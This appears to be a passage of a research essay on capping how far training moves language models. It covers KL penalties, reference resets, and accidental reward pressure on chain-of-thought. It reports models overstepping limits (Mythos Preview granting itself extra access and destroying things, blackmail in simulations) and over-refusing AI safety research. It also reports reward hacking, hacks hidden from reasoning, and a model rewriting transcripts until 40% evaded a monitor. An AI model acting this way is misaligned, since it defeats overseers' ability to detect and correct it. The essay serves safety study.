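Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether penalizing distance prevents the broad harm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly bad code or on bad legal, medical or security advice, then asked it general questions. The table gives the share of answers that a language-model judge found misaligned. Each figure comes from one training run. The method in the last column has no distance limit. It instead mixes in 5% of ordinary, helpful examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them especially low probability.

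| Harmful training data | No safeguard | KL penalty | Selected good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The KL penalty removed about nine-tenths of the broad misalignment in every case, which is good evidence that limiting distance can help. But the selected examples reduced misalignment slightly more without limiting how far the model could move. They also let the model learn the narrow task, whereas the KL penalty roughly halved how often the model produced the insecure code.

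To test how the penalty affects harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues created an arithmetic task in which the operators swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiply. Ordinary training raised the model's score to between 30% and 38%, but with the KL penalty it stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did less damage on more realistic tasks. It slightly improved answers to questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and reduced accuracy from 91% to 88% in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would block harmless learning for real customers.

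They also tried penalizing a second measure, the distance between the two models' internal activations, but this hardly changed the rate of misaligned answers, at least at the strength they chose. They cite 2026 work by Soligo and others, which found that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to a model's parameters than becoming misaligned on only one subject. If so, a limit on parameter change would favour the more dangerous outcome. The same work found the KL defence fragile, because a little further training without the penalty let the misalignment spread again.

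The prompts used to compute the penalty also matter. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the harmful training data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, computed it on a limited set of examples of good behaviour that the developer wants to preserve. In their 2025 comparison of seven methods, this simple penalty outperformed more sophisticated ones, though every gain in alignment still came with some loss of capability. They also found that merely mixing good examples into the training data was not enough. This fits reasonably well with Kaczér and colleagues' results, in which randomly chosen examples protected less reliably than selected ones.

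*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to give a misaligned answer the more closely its internal representation of the question resembles that of the harmful training data. A fixed set of test prompts could therefore miss most of the change if the prompts are very different from the training data. The finding comes from supervised training on fixed examples, and nobody has yet confirmed it for reinforcement learning.

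Averaging is also a problem when measuring harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides misalignment into eight behaviours and measures each as a change from the base model, with harmless fine-tuning on similar data as a control. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways, and a low overall rate could hide a large shift in one behaviour. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so any particular model's profile may be partly due to chance.

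## How distance adds up over successive training runs

Limits on KL divergence and probability ratios restrict a model's distance from a single reference model. But a commercial model usually goes through many training runs, and developers often replace the reference along the way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek, describes a reasoning model called R1-Zero that went through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Every 400 steps, the developers made the latest model the new reference. The penalty therefore never measured the model's distance from a version more than 400 steps old.

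### What developers do about distance now

The first developers to train language models on human feedback, in 2019, came closer to setting a budget than most developers do today. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that they chose a target KL divergence and used a controller that raised the penalty when the model was above the target and lowered it when the model was below, by at most 2% per step. Runs with different random seeds ended up at the same distance. A widely used training library has since deleted its version of the controller, and developers have gone back to a small fixed penalty or none.

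The fixed KL penalties have very small weights. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a weight of 0.001. *Euston* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements, uses the same weight and describes it as low. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses 0.0001.

Suppose a checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty applies to the whole answer. A model that goes from being right once in a million tries to being right every time moves 13.8 nats. With a penalty weight of 0.001, that move subtracts 0.014 from the reward, while the improved accuracy adds almost 1. A penalty this small may steady the training, but it does little to stop the model from changing in whatever way raises the reward.

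Other developers drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe for reasoning models, omits it as unnecessary, on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *GLM-5* (2026) removes it from reasoning training to speed up improvement. Lambert reports that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which Lambert also worked on, gives a recipe for training agents that operate a computer through its command line. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has none.

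This is partly because developers trust programmed rewards more than learned judges, and partly because long tasks with tools have a different problem. The copy of the model that generates answers can diverge from the copy being trained. GLM-5's developers ignore any token whose probability differs between the copies by more than a factor of two. This protects individual updates but does not keep the model close to its starting point. According to Lambert's *Regularization*, a KL penalty remains the most common control in training on human feedback as of 2026.

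Recent evidence also supports keeping the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces and compares their scores on recorded steps with their success on live tasks. The correlation was 0.76 across all models but only 0.63 for those trained without a KL penalty, whose outputs also became much less varied. If this holds more widely, safety tests in artificial settings will predict real behaviour better for models trained with a penalty.

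*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that compares only the reference model's correct answers with the new model's correct answers. A model that goes from 10% to 100% correct incurs no penalty if the mix of its correct answers stays the same.

Such a measure could also detect some of the damage from a flawed checker. In the earlier example, a cap of 0.92 nats on ordinary KL allowed both a policy that is right 75% of the time and one that is right only 11%. Measured over accepted answers alone, the better policy's distance is zero, because three quarters of its accepted answers are right, the same share as in the reference model. The worse policy's distance is 0.94 nats.

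Published recipes usually give the weight of the KL penalty, which is a poor guide to how far the model moved during training. But developers can measure that distance without penalizing it. Lambert shows public logs from a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model where the software recorded KL throughout, even though the penalty was set to zero.

### Why reinforcement learning moves less than imitation

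Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to keep a model fairly close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. When models from the two methods were equally good at the new task, the reinforcement learning models kept more of their earlier abilities.

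KL divergence from the starting model predicted how much a model forgot. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve relating forgetting to KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method produced the model. For the language models, it explained 71%. Both figures use KL averaged over the original model's outputs. The more usual KL, averaged over the new model's outputs, explained 93% in the image experiment, while measures of how much the parameters had changed explained only 34% to 58%.

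To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own outputs moved it less than the two that trained on fixed examples. Whether a method also used wrong answers made no difference.

A model that learns from its own outputs can only reinforce answers it already gives. If it is right 10% of the time, the nearest policy that is always right keeps the correct answers in their old proportions and drops the rest. That policy is log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the nearest such policy. Imitation moves the model toward the examples it is given, even if it rarely produced such answers before. If the example is a correct answer that the model used to give once in a million tries, a policy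 that always gives it is 13.8 nats from the original.

The source of the training examples matters more than the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the set of correct labels nearest to the starting model in the image experiment, a model that imitated them forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. They did not test frontier models, and forgetting is not the same as harm. The result complicates a budget because imitating careful human examples may use more nats than training against a flawed judge, so a cap that treats both alike could push developers towards the flawed judge, which is riskier.

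### Ten runs of 2 nats

Suppose ten training runs each move a model 2 nats, and the developer resets the reference after every run. The ten measurements add up to 20 nats, but the final model may be 200 nats from the original.

A simple model shows why. Let a policy's output be a single number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let training shift the average by m without changing the spread. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is then

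KL = m²/2

A run of 2 nats shifts the average by 2. Ten runs in the same direction shift it by 20, for a total distance of 20²/2 = 200 nats. In general, k runs of e nats each in the same direction add up to k² × e nats.

The total distance after ten training runs of 2 nats each depends on the direction of each shift. If each run shifts a different independent feature, the distances add up to 20 nats. If every second run undoes the one before it, the total is zero. In the bell-curve model, a cautious auditor can add the square roots of the ten distances and square the sum, which gives 200 nats and never understates the total.

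Movement in one direction is realistic, at least within a run, because it would produce the quadratic growth in KL that Gao and colleagues measured. Recipes that measure distance only from the previous version would miss this growth. *ReNCE* (2026) adjusts its penalty to aim for a KL of 0.01 between the current policy and the previous one. In the bell-curve model, a thousand such moves in one direction would put the policy 10,000 nats from where it started, although the individual measurements add up to 10.

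For rare outputs, even the square-root method can understate the total. In the earlier example, the reference model gives weapon instructions once in a billion tries. If each run is capped at 1 nat, the first run can raise that probability to 6%. If the reference is then reset to the trained model, the second run can raise the probability to 58%. After another reset, the third can raise it to 100%, which takes only about half a nat. The final model is then 20.7 nats from the original, but adding the three distances gives less than 3 nats, and the square-root method gives less than 9. A single cap of 3 nats from the original model would have limited the probability to 17%. Finding the true total requires comparing the final model directly with the original.

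Maximum probability ratios are easier to track. If one run makes no output more than 3 times as likely and the next makes none more than 5 times as likely, the two together make none more than 15 times as likely. Because these limits multiply, their logarithms add, and the running total is always a valid upper limit on the logarithm of the combined ratio, though it can be a loose one. Ten runs with a ratio limit of e² each, or about 7.4, allow a total factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to 49%.

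Penalties weaken in a similar way when the reference changes. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is

new(y) = reference(y) × e^(reward(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Resetting the reference and training again on the same reward multiplies by the same exponential a second time. Ackermann and colleagues note that after i such rounds, the best policy is the one that a penalty of β/i would have given against the original reference.

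In the yes-or-no example with a penalty weight of 0.5, the best policy answers yes 88% of the time after one round, 98% after two and 99.8% after three. R1-Zero's training had 26 periods of 400 steps. If each period had reached its optimum, the combined effect would have matched a penalty weight of about 0.00004 instead of 0.001. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the effective weight was probably higher than 0.00004.

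### The case for resets

Developers have a good reason to reset the reference. The updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that with a fixed reference, reasoning training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL dominates the objective and suppresses the useful signal. ProRL, a 2025 training method, addresses this by periodically resetting the reference and the optimizer, the part of the training software that keeps a record of recent updates.

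Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also reset the reference model over a sequence of eight runs. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on a coding test dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. The finished model's average scores were 14.7% higher on mathematics and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles than the starting model's. The developers also reset the reference when KL rose suddenly, which returned the measured distance to zero at a point where developers following a distance budget would have reason to stop and investigate.

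Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* why a fixed reference can fail. They construct a case in which the starting model finds the best answer within about six tries on average. Basic reinforcement learning then raises the average reward but makes the best answer extremely unlikely, because decent answers replace it. With so few examples of the best answer left to learn from, recovery takes an exponentially large number of steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't help, because it has to be weak enough to let the model improve, and at that strength it pulls the model back only after the best answer has become extremely unlikely.

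Resets allow a strong penalty at every stage, so each stage makes a small, safe improvement, and the sequence can still reach the best policy however far away it is. This conflicts with a capped budget because the method relies on the total distance being unlimited. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct. If the judge is flawed, the same small steps lead just as reliably to whatever policy the judge scores highest.

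Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with a flawed judge and compared them with a penalty that weakened on a schedule, chosen so that both methods had the same best policy in every round. The weakening penalty did better than a fixed one, but resets achieved a higher true reward than either. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because each round keeps the model near a region where the judge was still accurate. The path a model takes during training therefore matters as well as the distance it moves, and a ban on resets could make some models worse.

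The strongest argument for repeated rounds involves new information. Gao and colleagues considered what would happen if developers collected fresh human feedback in each of k rounds and trained a new judge on it. Under their law for reinforcement learning, one round covering a distance d, the square root of KL, gains d(a − b log d) in true reward. If k rounds each cover d/k, the total is

R = k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

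so the rounds add b·d·log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. Splitting the same distance into four rounds raises the gain to 3.24. The peak also moves out to 118 nats, where the gain is 5.4, because each round can now go as far as the single round did.

The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, so each new judge must be as good on the current model's outputs as the first judge was on the original model's. It also assumes that d adds up across rounds, as it does in the bell-curve model when every run moves in the same direction. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. The calculation must fail once the rounds become very short, because otherwise a developer could gain without limit by dividing the distance into more and more rounds.

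If they roughly hold, the benefit comes from the fresh data, not the reset itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related point that limiting distance reduces the damage a bad proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. New feedback at least partly repairs it. A developer who resets the reference but keeps the old judge therefore cannot count on the extra b·d·log k.

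A developer could also use two references, calculating the training penalty against the latest checkpoint and separately comparing the model with the original. The developer would have to store the original and run it on a sample of outputs, which takes few resources compared with training.

### Distance that a run-by-run total leaves out

Even a total measured from the original reference can leave out optimization that happened in another model. Nvidia's eight runs began with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. A count that starts with Nvidia's first run omits both that training and R1's own two stages of reinforcement learning, the second of which lasted 1,700 steps.

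Imitation can pass on the effects of optimization without further use of the reward. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model to imitate the outputs of another that had been trained by reinforcement learning, and the imitating model showed the same trade-off between new skill and forgetting. Bad habits could presumably spread this way too. DeepSeek used its learned judges of general answers only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Any habits R1 did pick up from those judges could have passed to the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

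The same thing happens within a single laboratory. Between R1's two stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model generate answers, kept the good ones and trained it to imitate them. Choosing which answers to keep is a form of optimization, so this imitation stage adds optimization too. Suppose a developer keeps the best of ten answers to every prompt, trains a model to imitate them perfectly, and does this three times. Choosing the best of ten answers that were each the best of ten gives the best of a hundred, so the third model's answers match the best of a thousand from the original. The usual formula gives 1.4 nats for each round, which sums to 4.2, but the true total distance from the original model is 5.9 nats.

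Training GLM-5 for one goal after another weakened its earlier skills, so in the last training stage its developers used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers to restore those skills. This could move the model closer to one earlier checkpoint and further from another, and no single number for the stage would describe both changes.

Optimized models also help write the tests. Ivison and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate most of the material for 13,565 training tasks, including the programs that check the answers. A second model reviewed the tasks, judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce the right solution, and repaired them. Any flaws left in such checks will shape the trained model, even though it never imitates the models that wrote them.

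When developers merge two or more models by averaging their parameters, the parents' records don't show how far the merged model has moved from their common ancestor, so someone would have to measure it. If a system instead picks one of two models at random for each answer, its KL divergence from the ancestor is at most the average of theirs. Averaging the parameters doesn't guarantee this limit, because a model's outputs don't change in proportion to its parameters.

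Distance is hardest to track when a developer pretrains a new model from scratch on different text. The new model will phrase things differently from the old one even before any training on rewards. A difference of only 0.1 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 1,000-token answer, which could hide any change that matters for safety. The two models may also divide text into different tokens, in which case an auditor cannot compare them token by token. In practice, the running total has to restart at zero with each newly pretrained model.

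Starting the new model's distance at zero is not quite right either, because the model may have learned from the old ones. GLM-5's developers added artificially generated examples of agents at work during mid-training, a stage that comes before the model learns to be an assistant. If an optimized model produced those examples, its habits are already in the starting point used to measure distance in later stages.

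### Which ancestor to trust

The raw pretrained model is the natural reference for measuring distance because it has had the least exposure to rewards. But it is not safe in any ordinary sense. It will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe, and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests uses up some of the allowed distance. The model from the imitation stage already behaves like an assistant, but the examples it was trained on may come from an earlier optimized model. The last released model has a record of real use, but if each release becomes the reference for the next, ten generations of 2 nats each can again put the newest model 200 nats from the first.

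A cap on probability ratios lets a developer compare these choices directly, because a model's expected harm is at most the ancestor's expected harm times the maximum ratio between them. Suppose the original model produces one harmful output in a billion, and each of ten runs has a ratio limit of e². The limit on the final model's rate of harm is then 49%, which is too high to be useful. But suppose tests after the seventh run show a rate of at most one in a million. The remaining three runs have a combined ratio limit of e⁶, or about 400, so the final model's limit is 0.04%. The more recent ancestor gives a much better guarantee, even though it may be a thousand times as harmful as the original.

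That guarantee depends on the tests. To be 95% confident that a model does harm less than once in a million outputs, testers need about 3 million outputs without a single harmful one. The prompts must resemble those in real use, and the testers must recognize harm when they see it. Testers would need about 3 billion harmless outputs to confirm the original model's rate of one in a billion, so trust in a pretrained model has to rest largely on argument.

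It therefore makes sense to let a developer move the trusted reference forward when there is new evidence about the model, but not merely because a run has ended. The older model is still worth keeping as long as it can be compared with the newer reference. If the tests missed a slow change that began before the seventh run, that change would be part of the baseline for measurements from the newer reference, and only a comparison with the older model could reveal it.

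## The pressure laboratories already report: rewards that touch reasoning and safety tests

Moving a trusted reference forward requires good evidence about the newer model, but training can spoil that evidence while barely changing the model's output distribution. Suppose a model has a bad habit and mentions it in its written reasoning in 1% of its outputs. Training then eliminates those outputs without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. The new model's KL divergence from the old one is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, and no output has become more than about 1.01 times as likely. Any workable cap on KL divergence or on the maximum probability ratio would allow this change, even though the habit may be as common as before.

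Both caps limit how much more likely an output can become, but they hardly limit the disappearance of outputs that were already rare. If the KL divergence were averaged over the reference model's outputs instead, it would be infinite if the mentions disappeared completely, but only 0.036 nats if they fell to one output in 10,000.

### Why developers read the reasoning

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut the developer did not intend. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, reported that agents found more complex and less visible hacks with more reinforcement learning. The only general remedy was human monitoring, which was unlikely to keep up. Written reasoning offered another way to notice a hack, since a model often writes down what it is about to do. OpenAI has since warned that if models learn to reshape their reasoning when they know it is monitored, tests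 could overestimate how safe the models are.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, relies on the argument that if a topic is missing from a model's reasoning, the model probably has not worked through that topic in many steps. This is a weaker claim than saying the reasoning gives a complete account of how the model reached its answer, which Anthropic has little confidence is true of any leading model. In one test on mathematics problems, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and its performance did not suffer, so the useful content was in the readable meaning of the text.

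If that is right, a complicated harmful plan should still leave traces in the model's reasoning when training puts pressure on that reasoning, while a simple tendency might leave none. A monitor might then still catch a harmful action in progress, but researchers could lose the occasional remark that would have revealed the model's bad aims.

### Three disclosures

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, together with its reward. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases this code included a learned judge. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

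Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on long transcripts rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable overall, so the rise cannot be attributed to the error.

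In May 2026, OpenAI reported a similar mistake in several models. Language models that graded outputs during training could also read the reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that saw OpenAI's report in draft, wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood was unsure whether that was a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or of only one portion.

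OpenAI checked for damage and found that seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores. A measure of how well a monitor can predict behaviour from the reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

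Neither company found clear harm, but Google did in a run where the pressure was much more direct. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described how a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

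*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report, which also says that features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46.

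The same arithmetic leaves 80 openly discussed hacks at the end, down from 89. This fall of about a tenth is much smaller than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms, so the model must have used fewer of those terms even in many cases where it still mentioned the hack. A monitor that searched for particular words would have lost more of its signal than a careful reader.

Google's evidence is stronger because it includes a comparison. In a similar run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But the result comes from one small run that did not contribute to any production model, and that run's penalty applied directly to the behaviour under study. The result cannot be scaled to Anthropic's 8% or OpenAI's 1.5%, where the reward may have depended on the reasoning only slightly or not at all.

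### From a share of episodes to an amount of pressure

A share of episodes is a measure of exposure. To get from exposure to pressure, Redwood Research in effect multiplies three numbers:

pressure = share of episodes affected × part of the reward that depends on the reasoning × total training

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share is 1.5%. Only an upper limit is available for the second number. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. Redwood supposes that changing the prompt might alter 3% of the verdicts, in which case an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would go unnoticed.

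The third number is secret, so Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. The result is

0.015 × 0.01 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

If the guesses are right, the reasoning could have changed the reward for at most that much text. Redwood thinks the effect on the graders could easily be closer to 0.1%, which would lower the figure to 150 million.

Multiplying in this way assumes that weak pressure over many episodes has the same effect as strong pressure over few. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, a million episodes would change it about as much as 100 episodes in which it accounted for all of the spread. Redwood expects this to hold for the simplest training algorithm when each step is small, and knows of no strong evidence against it. It may not hold for algorithms that divide each reward by the spread among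 several answers to the same prompt, because when all the answers are equally good at the task, a tiny difference due to the reasoning can count as much as a large one.

Redwood also describes one way OpenAI's tests could miss an important change in the model's reasoning. If the model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only there, that would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million (the review prints a figure ten times higher). The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the general measure of how useful the reasoning is to a monitor would not change.

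Whether the model would learn this depends on the total number of bad marks. In a run of a million episodes, it would probably learn very little from 15 of them. In a run of a billion there would be 15,000, which might be enough. OpenAI's staff know the real number, but nobody else can finish the calculation because the scale of reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive. Redwood considers it plausible that even the scaled-down amount exceeds the training in almost any published experiment on how quickly reasoning becomes less informative.

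OpenAI ran its own experiments, and all but one applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any released model had. Redwood finds them compelling for the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare remarks about bad aims might respond to the pressure at a different speed. Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused, and put the chance that training had suppressed such remarks at about 3%.

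Redwood suggests reporting the average difference between rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training. This would replace the guess of 1% with a measurement and reveal nothing about scale. The final product is harder to publish, because anyone who knew the other two numbers could divide by them to recover the secret total. An outside auditor could check the product confidentially.

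### Measuring the effect on a trait

Another approach starts from the behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For one training step it can be written as

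change in the trait's frequency = covariance of [has the trait] with [new(y) / old(y)]

with the covariance taken over the old model's outputs. The second bracket is the probability ratio that a distance budget already uses. If 1% of outputs mention a shortcut and a training step halves the probability of each, the covariance is −0.005, and the mentions fall to 0.5%. The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any training method. Its use is in tracing a change to its source, since a developer can compare how strongly a trait goes together with each part of the reward.

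In the paper's experiments on small language models, traits became more common when they correlated positively with the reward and rarer when they correlated negatively, and the equation tracked both changes closely. The researchers rewarded actions according to their quality, then made a trait correlate with that quality. A trait can therefore spread or fade even if no reward code checks for it. If no output shows the trait, training cannot change how common it is in this way.

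A count based on what the reward code can see can be zero while the reasoning is still under pressure. Redwood points out that training on final answers sometimes also changes the reasoning, and that models trained to imitate earlier models may inherit their habits. Both effects might be larger than that of the accidental grading. Anthropic mentions an example from its own models. Mythos Preview learned early on from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from still older ones, and some of those had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

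The imitation stage may matter more than reinforcement learning. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, by a Google DeepMind interpretability team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and imitation together. The team does not extend the finding to other model families and expects it may change in future versions of Gemini. For Gemini at least, a ledger of only reinforcement learning episodes would leave out the stages that did most to shape the model's safety.

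### Keeping a test out of training

Safety tests can lose their value in the same way as written reasoning. A model trained on a test may learn to pass it without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic warns that a developer can get the same result without training on the test, by repeatedly adjusting the training and checking the score after each change.

Anthropic's approach copies a standard practice in machine learning, where researchers keep separate data for training, tuning and a final test. The final test consists of audits, monitoring during training and monitoring of deployed models, and Anthropic says it doesn't train or tune against any of these while developing a fix. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a small fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the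 small test nor the audits and monitoring.

In one fairly simple case, a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance between two existing datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Correcting the imbalance fixed the problem without any training on safety research requests, so those requests could still serve as a fair test. Fixing a tendency to blackmail people in simulated office scenarios took several months. Anthropic has not tried to fix some other problems, including unprompted whistleblowing, because it has not yet studied their causes well enough.

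When Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, it found that the model sometimes gave itself extra access or destroyed things to get round an obstacle. The company added training tasks that penalize this behaviour, and built them without checking the results against its safety tests. The tasks reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the job, because rewarding completion could have taught it to misbehave less visibly.

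The separation is incomplete because developers still use held-out monitoring to decide which problems to fix. Information therefore flows from the final test into training, though slowly and through human judgement. Public test sets are easier to protect because they often contain a distinctive string that lets developers filter them out of the training data. Anthropic judges the remaining risk to be low, but the evidence for this is its own description of its procedures.

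One of its experiments shows how much less a monitor can detect once something optimizes against it. The training monitor reliably flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. Researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had caught. After a single attempt, every hack still scored high enough to count as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% no longer did. Anthropic calls the second condition unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor, but that defence holds only while the monitor is kept separate from training.

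### Choosing among finished runs

A laboratory can put pressure on a safety test even if no reward ever depends on it. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model that differ only in their random seeds, tests them all, and releases the one with the best safety score. This is best-of-n sampling with whole training runs as the draws. By the usual formula, the distance is at most

log 20 − 19/20 = 2.05 nats

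The figure compares running the recipe once with running it 20 times and keeping the winner. It does not measure how far the released model is from its reference. All 20 versions, including the winner, could be 30 nats from the reference, so an audit of the released model would not detect the selection. The laboratory would have to record how many versions it compared.

This kind of selection mainly distorts the score. Suppose all 20 versions give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the test has 200 prompts. By luck alone, the best version will show a rate of about 2.4% on average, though its true rate is still 5%. Retesting that version on fresh prompts takes little effort and corrects the error, provided the laboratory doesn't pick another version whenever the second result is worse than it hoped.

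Selection can help when the versions really differ, though noise still inflates the winner's score. The danger is a rare model that does well on the test for the wrong reasons, such as recognizing tests. If one run in 1,000 produces such a model and it always gets the top score, selection raises the chance of releasing one from 0.1% to almost 2%.

Measuring repeated tuning in nats can understate how strongly it favours particular outcomes. Suppose a laboratory makes ten changes in a row, each time training two versions from the last model it kept and continuing with the one that scores better. Each choice uses at most 0.19 nats, so the ten use at most 1.9, slightly less than the maximum for a single choice among 20 versions. Both procedures train 20 versions. But each of the ten choices can make an outcome up to twice as likely, so together they can make a particular sequence of outcomes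 up to 1,024 times as likely, compared with 20 times for the single choice.

### What a count by target would catch

Two nats of optimization on arithmetic would count the same in a single total as two nats on a safety test, even though the arithmetic training might leave every source of evidence about the model intact while the other might make its main safety score nearly worthless. Google's run is the clearest case for counting them separately, because the evidence and the behaviour moved in opposite directions. A useful record would list each monitor, test and kind of reasoning that developers rely on, and how much of the training could respond to it. The disclosures show that laboratories can report at least the share of episodes involved, and a rule could require it.

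However, the shares are hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's 8% counts episodes in which reward code had access to the reasoning, whether or not the code used it. A laboratory with a smaller share might have put far more pressure on its model if the reasoning strongly affected its grader's scores.

So far, developers have mostly found these errors late. OpenAI found its own by building a detector and running it on past training runs. Anthropic's 8% error had affected the training of three models by the time the company disclosed it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier exposures at Anthropic, involving Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. When Opus 4 was trained, it seems to have been unclear within the company whether avoiding such training was a priority. The Opus 4.6 exposure came from a separate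 error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

The same article, published before OpenAI's disclosure, praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Even specialists who follow these companies closely could not tell from outside whether it had done so.

Redwood thinks an inspector who knew what to look for would probably have caught the 8% error by looking at exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. The chance of missing it would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, at a rate of 0.01%, 100 samples would have about a 1% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 samples. Redwood suggests checking the end of training more heavily, because episodes there may have an outsized influence. It also proposes an automatic test that alters only the reasoning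 in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes.

Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken Anthropic a couple of weeks of one person's work. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its own written reasoning than any current model, and that this was also discovered late because the test that measures it did not exist when the model was released.

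## How an auditor could check the distance

The distance depends only on two stored models and a set of prompts, so anyone who can run both models can repeat the measurement. Finding out whether a grader saw a model's reasoning is harder, because the auditor needs the records of the training run.

### From two stored models to a number

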